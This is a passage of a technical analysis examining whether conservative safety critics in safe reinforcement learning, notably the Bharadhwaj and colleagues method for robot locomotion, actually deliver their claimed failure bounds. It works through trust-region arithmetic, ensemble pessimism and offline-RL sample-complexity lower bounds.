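A trust region makes this worse by keeping each policy close to the previous one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit each change to 0.01 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the buffer held only the previous policy's data, the sum would be at most about 0.02, and with α = 0.5 one update would raise the average by about 0.01. Data from older policies increase the overestimate because those policies differ more from the current one, but that difference also makes the data less informative about the states the current policy will visit.

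Small changes can still add up, because each raised estimate is part of the target for the previous step. If every state had the mix of actions in the example above, an average rise of 0.056 per update would accumulate to 0.056/(1 − γ), or 5.6 at γ = 0.99. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the estimate at 1, so this critic would rate nearly everything as certain failure. They note that with a very large α, no action would pass the safety check and the robot would stop acting. After 100 tries, their program therefore takes the candidate with the lowest estimate, even if it is above the threshold.

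### The original theorem and its coverage condition

The other training rule of Kumar and colleagues, which gives a bound for every action, leaves out the term that favours low estimates for the actions in the data. With the sign reversed for danger, each update becomes

Q(s, a) = target + α · μ(a)/β(a)

where μ is a distribution over actions that the designer chooses. No estimate goes down. In the two-action example, with μ = π and α = 0.1, the long stride goes up by 0.0625 and the short step by 0.25. The average rise is 0.156, almost three times as much as before. That is the price of the stronger bound.

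Their theorem for this rule, again with the sign reversed, is that with probability at least 1 − ω

Q̂(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) + α · A(s, a) − B(s, a)

for every action a in every state s that appears in the data. Q̂ is the critic's final estimate and Q the true value. A is the discounted sum of μ/β along the path the policy goes on to take. B is a similar sum of allowances for sampling error, each of which shrinks with the square root of the number of times the data contain that state and action. If α is large enough for α · A to exceed B everywhere, the estimate is at least as high as the true value for every action in those states.

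The theorem's coverage condition allows μ to give probability in each state only to actions that appear in the data for that state. For simplicity, the derivation uses the stronger assumption that every possible action appears in the data for every recorded state.

The formula divides by β, so it is undefined when β is zero. If the policy takes an action that is missing from the data, no squared term limits that action's estimate, and the loss keeps falling as the estimate rises. In a table, the estimate would rise to the cap of 1, which errs on the side of caution. If an action appears in neither the data nor the policy, the loss does not affect its estimate, which stays at its arbitrary starting value. In a network, training on similar actions also changes the estimates for unseen actions.

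For the safety critic's rule, the theorem covers only the average over the policy's actions, and A becomes the discounted sum of Σ(π − β)²/β. The required α is inversely proportional to that sum, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches the data, even though that is when the data best describe the policy's actions.

Neither version is easy to apply to a walking robot. Joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so almost every state-action pair occurs at most once in the data. For a pair that never occurs, the sampling allowance is at least as large as the range of possible values. The theorem explains why the penalty pushes the average in the right direction, but for such a robot it does not establish the overestimate that Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume in their high-probability bound on failures.

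### Pessimism from disagreement

Instead of adding a penalty, the designer can train several critics (an ensemble) on the same data, each from different random initial weights, and use the highest estimate of failure probability. The critics should agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so taking the highest estimate adds a larger safety margin in unfamiliar states. If each of five critics independently had an even chance of estimating too low, the highest estimate would be too low only about 3% of the time.

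However, the critics are not independent, because they share a buffer. If it contains no falls, all five can give low estimates of danger everywhere. The reversed penalty can raise estimates even without falls in the buffer, but which estimates it raises has little to do with actual danger.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches on reward estimates for a simulated hopping robot, where a conservative estimate is a low one. On three datasets, their method's estimates were 7 to 43 points below the true value. The lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 networks was still between about 2,500 and 885,000 points too high, and smaller ensembles did worse. These networks learned from a fixed dataset, and nothing capped their output. Estimates of failure probability capped at 1 cannot have errors that large, but all the critics in an ensemble can still underestimate the probability.

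Ju and colleagues use a milder form of pessimism. Instead of relying on the single most pessimistic critic, they average the estimates of the more pessimistic ones, a measure called the conditional value at risk. They also store safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each training batch from each, so that the critics keep training on unsafe examples even when failures become rare.

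This rebalancing can also inflate the estimates. If 1% of states precede a fall but half of each batch consists of such states, a state with a true danger of 1% gets an estimate near 50%. Ju and colleagues also give less weight to falls that lie further ahead, which lowers the estimates. The output is therefore better read as a score than as a probability.

The safety filter adjusts an action when its predicted safety is too low. Greater disagreement among the critics in the ensemble makes the safety estimate more cautious, but it also makes the filter's correction smaller for the same predicted shortfall, because the designers allow a larger violation where the prediction is uncertain.

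Another option is to leave the critics unbiased and penalize the policy for choosing actions on which they disagree. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five cost critics and add a multiple of their standard deviation to the predicted cost when updating the policy. The multiple comes from a formula for pricing financial options and is only about 0.002 with the default settings. The penalty has no effect unless the separate control on average cost is active.

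Hou and colleagues state that their penalty is neither a tail probability nor an error bound and provides no safety guarantee. They contrast it with a 2026 method by Demiray, Ceyani and Oguz, which builds the conservative cost itself from an ensemble's mean and spread. A bound for either method would require evidence that the critics' spread is at least as large as their error, and agreement among the critics does not show this.

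### Aiming for an accurate probability

Jang and colleagues object to deliberate overestimates because they make a robot give up performance for no gain in safety. They also argue that an artificial discount factor can undermine a guarantee. EigenSafe instead aims to track the true probability of survival. Let Z(t, s) be the probability that a robot starting in state s has not failed after t steps. While the robot is still up,

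Z(t + 1, s) = E[Z(t, s′)]

with no discount. Letting t go to infinity would not help, because almost any robot subject to random disturbances falls eventually, and every state would then have a survival probability of zero. Jang and colleagues look at how fast the probability falls. After many steps it approaches

Z(t, s) ≈ c · φ(s) · g^t

where c is a constant. The number g, between 0 and 1, is the long-run chance of surviving one more step, and it is the same for every starting state. The function φ(s) measures how safe state s is compared with the others. In mathematical terms, g and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operation that advances the survival probability by one step.

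The safety critic is a version of φ that also takes the action as input. The program trains it on recorded steps so that its value one step later is, on average, g times its current value. It also keeps the largest value near 1 to rule out the useless solution in which φ is zero everywhere. More than one pair of g and φ satisfies this equation, so the method relies on repeated updates to converge to the dominant pair, as in the standard algorithm for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

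Limiting the failure probability of a long episode requires a very precise g. If c · φ(s) is about 1, g must be at least 0.99994 to keep the failure probability of a 500-step episode below 3%. At 0.9998, the robot would fall in 9.5% of episodes, so an error of 0.00014 in g is enough to triple the failure probability.

The method also needs recorded failures, and it may not distinguish a safe region from one with little data. Jang and colleagues warn that the method can overestimate safety while the policy and critic are still learning together, which is when the reversed penalty is supposed to protect the robot.

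## From an overestimating critic to a bound at every update

Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit how much more dangerous each new policy can be than the last. The old policy has already run, so its recorded falls give an estimate of its failure probability. The bound in their Theorem 1 is this estimate plus the most that one update can add, minus an amount for the critic's overestimate.

### The threshold for a single action

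The advantage of an action is its failure probability minus the old policy's average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the probability that the old policy fails from state s. Since the signal is failure, a positive advantage means the action raises the probability of failure above V(s). In the example with short steps (failure probability 0.02) and long strides (0.30), a policy that takes long strides 10% of the time has V(s) = 0.048. The advantage is 0.252 for the long stride and −0.028 for the short step, and these average to zero under the old policy. If a new policy takes long strides 15% of the time, its average advantage in that state is 0.014.

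An exact identity connects advantages in single states to the failure probability of a whole episode:

V_new − V_old = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)]

The average is over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which is roughly the effective number of time steps in a discounted sum. If the robot faces the choice between step and stride in 1% of those time steps, and otherwise acts as before, its failure probability rises by 100 × 0.01 × 0.014 = 0.014.

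To keep V_new within the limit χ, the average advantage must therefore be at most (1 − γ)(χ − V_old). Bharadhwaj and colleagues apply this limit to every single action, with the threshold

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂_old)

V̂_old is the share of episodes in the last epoch that ended in a fall, where an epoch is the batch of episodes between two policy changes. With χ = 0.03 and a fall rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. The program draws an action from the policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is at most ε. Otherwise it draws again. Since V(s) is never negative, an action's advantage is never larger than its failure probability, so an action that passes the check also has an estimated advantage of at most ε.

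### Lemma 1

If every action passes, then so does the average, and rearranging the threshold gives V̂_old + E[Â]/(1 − γ) ≤ χ, where Â is the critic's estimate of the advantage. Lemma 1 replaces both estimates with true values. With probability at least 1 − ω,

V_old + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)] ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ)

The sampling error ζ (zeta) is the amount by which the last epoch's fall rate may understate the old policy's true failure probability. The overestimation gap Δ is the average amount by which Â exceeds A, now taken over states the old policy visited and actions the new policy would take in them.

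This Δ measures the overestimate of the advantage, which can differ from the overestimate of the failure probability. A critic that adds 0.3 to every estimate is very conservative, but its Δ is zero because V(s) also rises by 0.3. Δ is positive only if the critic overestimates failure probability more for the new policy's actions than for the old policy's, which the reversed penalty encourages.

### From the old policy's states to the new policy's

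Lemma 1 does not yet bound the new policy's failure probability, because the exact identity averages over states that the new policy visits, and the program has data only from the old policy. For example, if the new policy makes a robot take more long strides, the robot will be off balance more often, in states that the old policy rarely reached.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived a bound on the error from using the old policy's states. It depends on the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. In the stride example, the distance is 0.05. The bound is

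V_new ≤ V_old + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)] + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV]

where D_TV is the total variation distance in a state, averaged over the old policy's states. The factor ε_C is the new policy's average advantage, ignoring its sign, in the state where that is largest. (It has no connection with the threshold ε.)

The allowance contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, so it grows with the square of the horizon. One changed action can alter all the states that follow, about 100 of them at γ = 0.99, and each altered state can add to the total danger.

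A trust region usually limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, rather than total variation. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other:

D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2)

If the average divergence over states is at most δ, then by Jensen's inequality the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2), which is 0.071 at δ = 0.01. In the stride example, the share of long strides can rise from 10% to nearly 15% with a divergence of 0.01.

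Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use one order in the algorithm and the other in the proof. This slip is harmless because total variation is the same in both directions, so Pinsker's inequality works with either order. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point for a related bound.

Putting Lemma 1 and the trust region into the inequality gives Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − ω,

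V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Without ζ and Δ, this is the bound on worst-case violation that Achiam and colleagues proved for their algorithm. Bharadhwaj and colleagues added those two terms as an allowance for sampling error and a credit for a pessimistic critic. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm is still a common starting point, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

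### The bound with the paper's own settings

The training runs used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. ε_C depends on the policy that the update will produce, so nobody can calculate it before the update, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the trivial bound ε_C ≤ 2 instead. The figures below come from putting these settings into the theorem and do not appear in their paper.

| Term | What it accounts for | Size |
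|---|---|---|
| χ | The designer's limit | 0.03 |
| ζ | Sampling error in the last fall rate | 0.12 for 100 episodes, by Hoeffding's inequality at 95% |
| Δ/(1 − γ) | The critic's overestimate | 100 × Δ |
| √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)² | New states after the update | 2,800 |

Δ would have to be at least 28 to cancel the last term. The critic's estimates are at most 1. If they are also at least 0, the estimated and true advantages both lie between −1 and 1, so Δ cannot exceed 2. Even if a critic could be wrong by 2 everywhere, the bound on the probability would still be about 2,600.

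True failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no advantage can exceed 1 in absolute value. The trivial bound on ε_C can therefore be lowered from 2 to 1, which halves the last term to 1,400 and the required Δ to 14.

If Δ could reach 2, the trust region would have to shrink to δ = 0.00005 for the terms to cancel, which is 1/200 of the value used in training. With a more believable Δ of 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.00000013.

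The discount factor matters even more than δ:

| γ | Weight of a fall 50 steps ahead | Last term at δ = 0.01 | Δ needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Practically 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 2,800 | 28 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 283,000 | 283 |

A critic with γ = 0.5 would give a usable bound, but a fall more than a few steps away would barely affect its estimate. Moving γ towards 1 brings the discounted value closer to the true failure probability but makes the bound on that value far looser. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) describes the same problem in the version for rewards, which degenerates as γ approaches 1 even though trust-region algorithms perform best when γ is close to 1.

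Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit because its constraint includes the allowance for new states. They noted that for γ near 1 this allowance is so large that the policy might barely change, so their practical algorithm omits it and uses a fixed trust region. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also omit it, calling it redundant because the trust region already limits the divergence. But a divergence limit of 0.01 still permits an allowance of up to 2,800.

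An engineer also can't count on the updates being much smaller than δ permits. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the usual trust-region update maximizes a linear function inside a rounded region, so its solution always lies on the edge. The algorithm therefore takes the largest step allowed, even though the theory favors the smallest. The safety critic's policy update works this way. It starts with a full-length step and shortens it only if the measured divergence exceeds δ.

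### Can a tighter proof rescue the bound?

Part of the 2,800 comes from treating ε_C as independent of the size of the update. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so a new policy that barely differs from it must have an average advantage near zero too. If the trust region held in every state, the total variation distance and ε_C would both be at most 0.071, and the last term would be 99. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form for language models, with the square of the largest total variation distance in place of the average distance.

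A bound of 99 is still vacuous. The trust region also limits only the average divergence across states, so a policy can change a lot in a few of them. Suppose a policy behaves exactly as before in 99% of states and has a divergence of 1 in the other 1%. Its average divergence is 0.01, so it satisfies the constraint even if the 1% are the states in which the robot has just stumbled.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no limit on the total expected divergence implies a limit on the largest divergence. They also calculate that, for a language model that writes 4,096 tokens (word fragments) with a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of up to 1,677, even though the reward cannot exceed 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with direct measurements of total variation. Both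 are still above 1, but the bound can be lower when the changes are concentrated in a few tokens.

They consider the classical bound acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps, which is also the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. Their formula gives an error at 100 steps of about 1 when the divergence per step is 0.0001, and again 99 when it is 0.01, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a fall, two steps that Li and colleagues use in their proofs give a simpler and much better bound. The robot's physics is the same under both policies, so the divergence between their distributions over whole episodes is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. For 500 steps with an average of δ, it is at most 500δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the two distributions then differ by at most √(250δ) in total variation, and the probability of any event, including a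 fall, cannot change by more than that:

V_new ≤ V_old + √(250δ)

This bound needs no critic and no discount factor. At δ = 0.01 it allows a change of 1.58, which is barely large enough to make the bound vacuous. To keep the change below 0.01, δ must be at most 0.0000004. Theorem 1 without any overestimate would need a δ about three million times smaller to guarantee the same limit.

Such a small δ slows learning. Suppose the policy adds random noise to its commands, as policies for continuous control often do. One update can shift the average command to a joint by 0.14 standard deviations of that noise with δ = 0.01, but by only 0.0009 with δ = 0.0000004. The policy therefore needs about 160 times as many updates to move equally far in a straight line. The designer also has to measure V_old again after each update, which requires the repeated counting that the critic was meant to avoid.

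### Why closer policies need a larger penalty

Shrinking δ reduces both the allowance for new states and the overestimate meant to cancel that allowance. Δ compares the critic's estimates for the new policy's actions with its estimates for the old policy's actions. If the two policies choose almost the same actions, their average estimates are almost the same, however pessimistic the critic is.

With estimates between 0 and 1, the new policy's average estimate can exceed the old policy's by at most the total variation distance between the two policies, which is at most √(δ/2) on average. The true difference can be at most the same amount in the other direction, so Δ is at most √(2δ), or 0.14 at δ = 0.01. The cap alone gives a much looser bound of 2. With the tighter bound, the overestimate subtracts at most 14 from the 2,800.

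A smaller trust region does not close the gap. The Δ that the theorem needs and the largest Δ that the policies permit both shrink with √δ, so their ratio stays the same:

needed Δ / largest possible Δ = γε_C/(1 − γ) = 198

With ε_C at its guaranteed value of 2, no choice of δ makes the terms cancel at γ = 0.99. Setting δ to 0.00005 works only if Δ can still be 2, but at that δ, Δ is at most 0.01. Cancellation would require proof that ε_C is below about 0.01, meaning that in every state the new policy's average danger is within one percentage point of the old policy's.

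The same conflict appears in the condition on α, the weight of the reversed penalty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapt this condition from Kumar and colleagues and state how large α must be to guarantee V_new ≤ χ. One update's overestimate is α times the sum Σ(π − β)²/β, which the trust region keeps to about 2δ, or 0.02, when the data come from the previous policy. An overestimate of 28 then needs

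α > 28 / 0.02 = 1,400

before any allowance for sampling error. The value used in training, 0.5, subtracts only about 1 from the bound.

Reducing δ to 0.00005 lowers the required overestimate from 28 to about 2. But it also lowers the sum from 0.02 to 0.0001, so the required α rises to about 20,000. The part of α that covers sampling error rises even faster, by a factor of 200. Older data in the buffer would make the sum larger, but the proof's condition uses only the policy from one iteration earlier.

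The condition also doesn't account for the cap of 1 on the critic's estimates. With α in the thousands, the estimates for many actions would reach the cap, and raising α further would not change them.

### Where the algorithm departs from the proof

The threshold ε is tiny in practice. With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, it is at most 0.0003, and it reaches that value only after an epoch without falls. After an epoch with a 5% fall rate, it is −0.0002, so no probability estimate can pass. In an epoch of 33 or fewer episodes, one fall makes the threshold negative.

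Even a perfect critic would reject most actions of an acceptable robot. If the old policy falls in 2% of episodes, within the limit of 3%, the threshold is 0.0001. At the start of an episode, the true failure probability of its actions averages 0.02 before discounting, which is 200 times the threshold. The lemma only needs a limit on the advantage, which averages zero over the old policy's actions. The program checks the failure probability instead, which is a much stricter test, and a deliberately pessimistic critic makes it stricter still. Since the true failure probability is at least 0, the critic cannot have overestimated an action that passes by more than 0.0003.

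After 100 rejected draws, the program executes the candidate with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is far above ε. This violates the assumption in the first line of the proof of Lemma 1 that every executed action met the threshold. Because ε is so small, this may be what usually happens.

Another gap is that the program checks actions drawn from the old policy, whereas the average in Lemma 1 is over the new policy's actions. Suppose the check blocks every long stride and the robot completes an epoch with only short steps. Every executed action has passed the check, but this does not limit how many long strides the next policy will propose.

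The critic's overestimate has the same problem. In the main text, Bharadhwaj and colleagues define Δ for the old policy's actions, whose estimates the penalty raised, but the appendix proof uses it for the new policy's actions. The update selects the new policy partly for its low estimated danger, so it will tend to favor actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

The check also changes what the fall rate measures, because the robot collects data by following the old policy with the most dangerous-looking actions removed. If the policy alone would fall in 10% of episodes and the check reduces this to 1%, then V̂_old is about 0.01, but the bound requires the policy's own rate of 0.10. More episodes would not reduce this error, because it does not come from sampling. The check may well make the robot safer than its policy alone, but the theorem's bound is for the policy without the check.

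The theorem can be read more charitably as a claim about updates that solve a constrained optimization problem, where one of the constraints is the inequality that Lemma 1 needs, evaluated at the new policy's actions. If the program solved that problem exactly, the proof would not need the check on individual actions. Instead, the program takes gradient steps on a weighted sum of reward and danger, and gradually adjusts the weight λ on danger according to whether the estimates exceed the limit.

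Achiam and colleagues compared this gradual adjustment, called primal-dual optimization, with their own method, which recalculates the weight from scratch at each update. They note that gradual adjustment guarantees the constraint only for the final policy, after convergence. In their tests, simulated agents had to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. Their method kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. The primal-dual version usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or undershot it before then, even with the same trust region. When a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, for example, its cost rose faster than the weight could adjust.

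The theorem's bound on the sampling error ζ contains a smaller mistake, probably a typo. It limits ζ to C′√(log(1/ω))/N, where C′ is a constant and N is the number of samples. The error of an average normally shrinks as 1/√N, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use √N when they prove Theorem 3. With the constant from Hoeffding's inequality and 95% confidence, reducing ζ to 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes per policy, compared with 122 if the error shrank as 1/N.

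The confidence 1 − ω covers only one update at a time. Even for one update, the result depends on both an accurate fall rate and a critic that overestimates. If each can fail with probability ω, the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2ω.

Finally, the paper defines the failure probability without a discount, but the inequality from constrained policy optimization applies to discounted sums. The old policy's undiscounted fall rate can safely replace its discounted value because it is never smaller. The inequality still bounds only the new policy's discounted value, so the new policy's undiscounted fall rate could exceed the bound.

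### What safety costs in reward

Theorem 2 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues is about how fast the policy approaches the best possible reward, V*. After T updates,

V* − V(T) ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K · (λ₀ + … + λ_{T−1})/(ηT)

Here |A| is the number of available actions, η is the learning rate, and the λ's are the weights on danger at each update. The first two terms come from an existing result for learning without a safety constraint, and both shrink in proportion to 1/T. The safety constraint adds the third term.

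Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the third term stays small because λ decreases at every update, which keeps the sum of the λ's bounded. But a decreasing λ can settle at a positive value, and normally does if the safety limit restricts the best policy. The sum then grows in proportion to T, so the third term does not shrink to zero.

The size of K is also unclear. The theorem states K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 5,600 with the paper's settings. But the derivation substitutes a lower limit on Δ into an expression that subtracts Δ, so the large term should have a minus sign. In their practical remarks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues treat the third term as negative for γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and any δ above 10⁻⁸, and conclude that learning with the constraint can have a better guaranteed rate than learning without it. That conclusion depends on the overestimate of at least 28, which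 a critic capped at 1 cannot produce.

Like many results about policy gradients, the theorem also depends on the number of actions. A robot that can set each joint to any angle has infinitely many actions, so the first term is infinite.

### The total number of failures

Theorem 1 allows up to χ failures per episode indefinitely. If χ stays at 0.03, the allowance for 10,000 episodes is 300 falls. Theorem 3 lowers the limit as training goes on, in proportion to 1/√t at episode t, and bounds the total number of failures after T recorded steps:

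total failures = O(√(|S| · |A| · T))

|S| is the number of possible states, |A| the number of actions, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". This growth is sublinear, meaning that the average number of failures per step goes to zero. Quadrupling the length of training only doubles the bound.

The proof sums the bound of Theorem 1 over all episodes. The total contribution of the limits χ_t grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If χ_t is 0.3/√t, for example, the limits allow about 60 falls in the first 10,000 episodes and about 600 in the first million. The total keeps rising even though the average drops from 0.006 to 0.0006 falls per episode.

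The factor with |S| and |A| comes from sampling error. The proof counts samples separately for each state-action pair, and the error for each pair shrinks with the square root of its count. The total error is largest when the robot spreads its experience evenly over all pairs, because then every count is small.

The proof of Theorem 1 drops the remaining terms, which are the overestimate and the allowance for new states. This is valid only if the overestimate is at least as large as the allowance at every update, which again means a Δ of 28 with the paper's settings. Otherwise each episode adds a fixed amount and the bound grows linearly. At 2,800 per episode, the bound would be useless from the first episode, since an episode can contain at most one fall.

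In continuous spaces, the factor |S| makes the result uninformative even if everything else holds. The simulated Laikago has 18 degrees of freedom. Describing each by a position and a speed takes 36 numbers, and dividing the range of each number into 10 intervals gives 10³⁶ states. The robot can fall at most once per step, so it has at most T failures even without the theorem. With a constant of 1, the bound √(|S| · |A| · T) is below T only when T is larger than |S| · |A|, which would take more than 10³⁶ steps. Finer intervals make |S| even larger, and with continuous states it is infinite.

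The bound can be meaningful in a small grid world. With 100 states and 4 actions, it starts to improve on one failure per step after 400 steps, and after a million steps it is 20,000 failures. Bounds for continuous spaces need an assumption that lets experience in one state count for similar states, and Theorem 3 does not include one.

The shrinking limit would also make the check on actions even harder to pass. In the example above, χ has fallen to 0.003 by episode 10,000, so the threshold ε is at most 0.00003.

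### The authors' practical remarks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They write that a very large α would satisfy the condition in principle but make the algorithm impractical. The critic would reject every action, and the program would keep drawing new ones forever. They present the limit of 100 draws as the remedy but accept that it violates the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They list as a limitation that their theory does not account precisely for the critic's errors in that phase.

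They did not simply use constrained policy optimization because it replaces the limit on danger with a linear approximation, which they say suits a continuous cost better than a signal that is 0 until the robot falls. Achiam and colleagues partly addressed such sparse signals by adding to the cost a learned model's probability of soon entering an unsafe state. They found that this extra pessimism almost completely made up for their method's approximation errors. The result supports the idea behind a conservative critic, but it comes from experiments on two simulated tasks and does not make the worst-case bound any smaller.

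The strength of the paper's safety claim depends on the version. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that the constraints "are satisfied with high probability during training" in the abstract on the conference's website, but that they "are likely to be satisfied with high probability" in another version. After Theorem 1, they still describe the failure probability as bounded by a small number that depends on the chosen limit, but the theorem does not establish this bound for the settings they used.

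Their main defense is empirical. They report that the guarantee holds during most of training, despite the early violations. But they observed only that the fall rate stayed below χ, which can happen whether or not the theorem's conditions are met.

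## Function approximation error and what training runs show

Theorem 1 subtracts a term to account for the critic overestimating danger, but a network's approximation error can also make the critic underestimate it. The error also spreads, because the target for each step includes the critic's estimate for the next step.

### How a small one-step error grows

Suppose a trained critic nearly satisfies the Bellman equation, so that each of its estimates differs from its own target by at most e. Let D be the largest difference between the critic's estimate and the true value in any state, for any action. The true value satisfies the equation exactly, so the critic's error at one step is at most e plus γ times its error at the next step. Hence

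D ≤ e + γ · D

and therefore

D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a one-step error e can grow a hundredfold. If e is 0.0003, the critic's estimate can be wrong by 0.03, which equals the safety limit in the walking example. If e is 0.01, the estimate can be wrong by 1, so it guarantees nothing about the failure probability. At γ = 0.999, e has to be ten times smaller for the same guarantee.

Ordinary mistakes can come close to this worst case. Suppose a robot has a 0.0002 chance of falling at each step, so it falls in about 9.5% of its 500-step episodes. While it is upright, its true discounted danger is 0.019. A critic that outputs zero for every upright state misses all of that danger, yet its one-step error is only about 0.0002. Its training loss is also only about 4% higher than an exact critic's, which makes the mistake hard to see. Most of the loss comes from randomness in when the robot falls,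 which no critic can remove.

Errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If the one-step errors along the robot's path were independent, with a typical size of e, the total error at γ = 0.99 would typically be about 7e instead of 100e. But a single network produces all the estimates, and it tends to make similar errors in similar states, so an engineer cannot count on this cancellation.

If every estimate is at least as high as its own target, then every estimate is an upper bound on the true discounted value. A designer who knew e could therefore guarantee an upper bound by adding e to every target. The estimates could then be up to 2e/(1 − γ) too high, which is 0.2 for e = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. The designer would also need to know e for every state the robot might enter, but the training loss only measures an average over the buffer.

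### Realizability and completeness

A true value function is realizable if the network can represent it with some setting of its weights. Completeness is a stronger condition, which requires that for every function the network can represent, including the wrong ones, it can also represent the Bellman targets calculated from that function. This matters because training passes through a long series of wrong estimates, and the network has to fit the targets from each of them. Kumar and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the learner can represent each successive estimate exactly.

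A small example shows how training can fail without completeness. A robot gets up from a crouch, stays standing and never falls, so its true danger is zero in both positions. The critic has a single weight w, and it estimates the danger as w for crouching and 2w for standing. Setting w to zero gives the exact answer, so the true function is realizable. At γ = 0.99, the target for both positions is 1.98w, because the robot is standing one step later. The critic cannot output the same nonzero number for both positions, so completeness fails. If the data contain both positions equally often, each least-squares update multiplies w by 1.188. An initial w of 0.001 grows to almost 1 after 40 updates, even though the data are free of noise and cover both positions.

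Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace examples of such divergence back to the 1990s. They also note that adding a single function to a complete class can make it incomplete, because the new function adds new targets. A larger network is therefore more likely to contain the true function, but it is not necessarily closer to completeness. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), a richer class can violate completeness more severely.

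### When good data are not enough

The crouching example is a counterexample to only one training rule. A rule that searched for the w with the smallest one-step error would find w = 0. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves the much stronger result that, for some problems, every method of learning from stored data needs an enormous number of samples.

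They consider a linear critic, which describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. They assume that every policy's true value function has this form and that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression would work well if episodes lasted one step.

In their construction, each time step has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not. The special state's features make its value √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state. From each ordinary state, one of the two actions leads to the special state at the next time step. An error in the estimated values at the last step therefore grows by a factor of √(d/2) with every step back towards the start.

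With d = 8, the error doubles at each step, so over 20 steps it grows by a factor of about a million. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting this growth takes on the order of a trillion samples. With far fewer, no method can reliably distinguish a policy worth 0 from a policy worth 1. In general, the required number of samples grows as (d/2)^H for an episode of H steps.

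Wang, Foster and Kakade also give a version closer to the problem of a falling robot. The only signal is +1 or −1 at the last step, and the data come from running an actual policy. If +1 stands for a fall, the evaluator has to distinguish a policy that always falls from one that falls half the time, which again requires a number of samples exponential in the length of the episode. This version assumes a linear value function only for the policy under evaluation.

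They show that either completeness or a close match between the data and the policy would avoid the problem. Without completeness, their bound on the squared error contains a mismatch factor for each step, and these factors multiply. Over 500 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step grows to about 145, and a factor of 1.1 grows to about 5 × 10²⁰.

Foster and colleagues assume much better data coverage, a condition called concentrability, because the special states are missing from the data and poor coverage might explain the difficulty. In their construction, any state-action pair that some policy reaches with probability p at some time step makes up at least p/16 of the data. The critic chooses between only two candidate functions, one of which is exactly right.

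Retold for a robot with short episodes, the construction offers a choice between two paths at the start. One path has a known danger of 0.375. The other leads to one of a huge number of intermediate states, from which the robot may fall. The data sample all the intermediate states evenly, but the robot can reach only some of them, and nobody knows which. There are two possible worlds:

| | World A | World B |
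|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states the robot can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a fall from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded steps from intermediate states that end in a fall | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The robot should take the uncertain path in world A and avoid it in world B, but the recorded fall rate is the same in both. The unreachable states do not help distinguish the worlds either, because they lead to another outcome that is equally common in both and whose danger does not appear in the data. A method can identify the world only if the same intermediate state appears several times in its data, and repeats are rare when there are many states.

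Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. For a world of this kind with 10³⁶ states, the earlier count for a coarsely divided Laikago, their proof shows that no method could identify the right world with more than 75% reliability from 50 billion samples or fewer. The result also applies to estimating the value of a single fixed policy, which is the safety critic's task.

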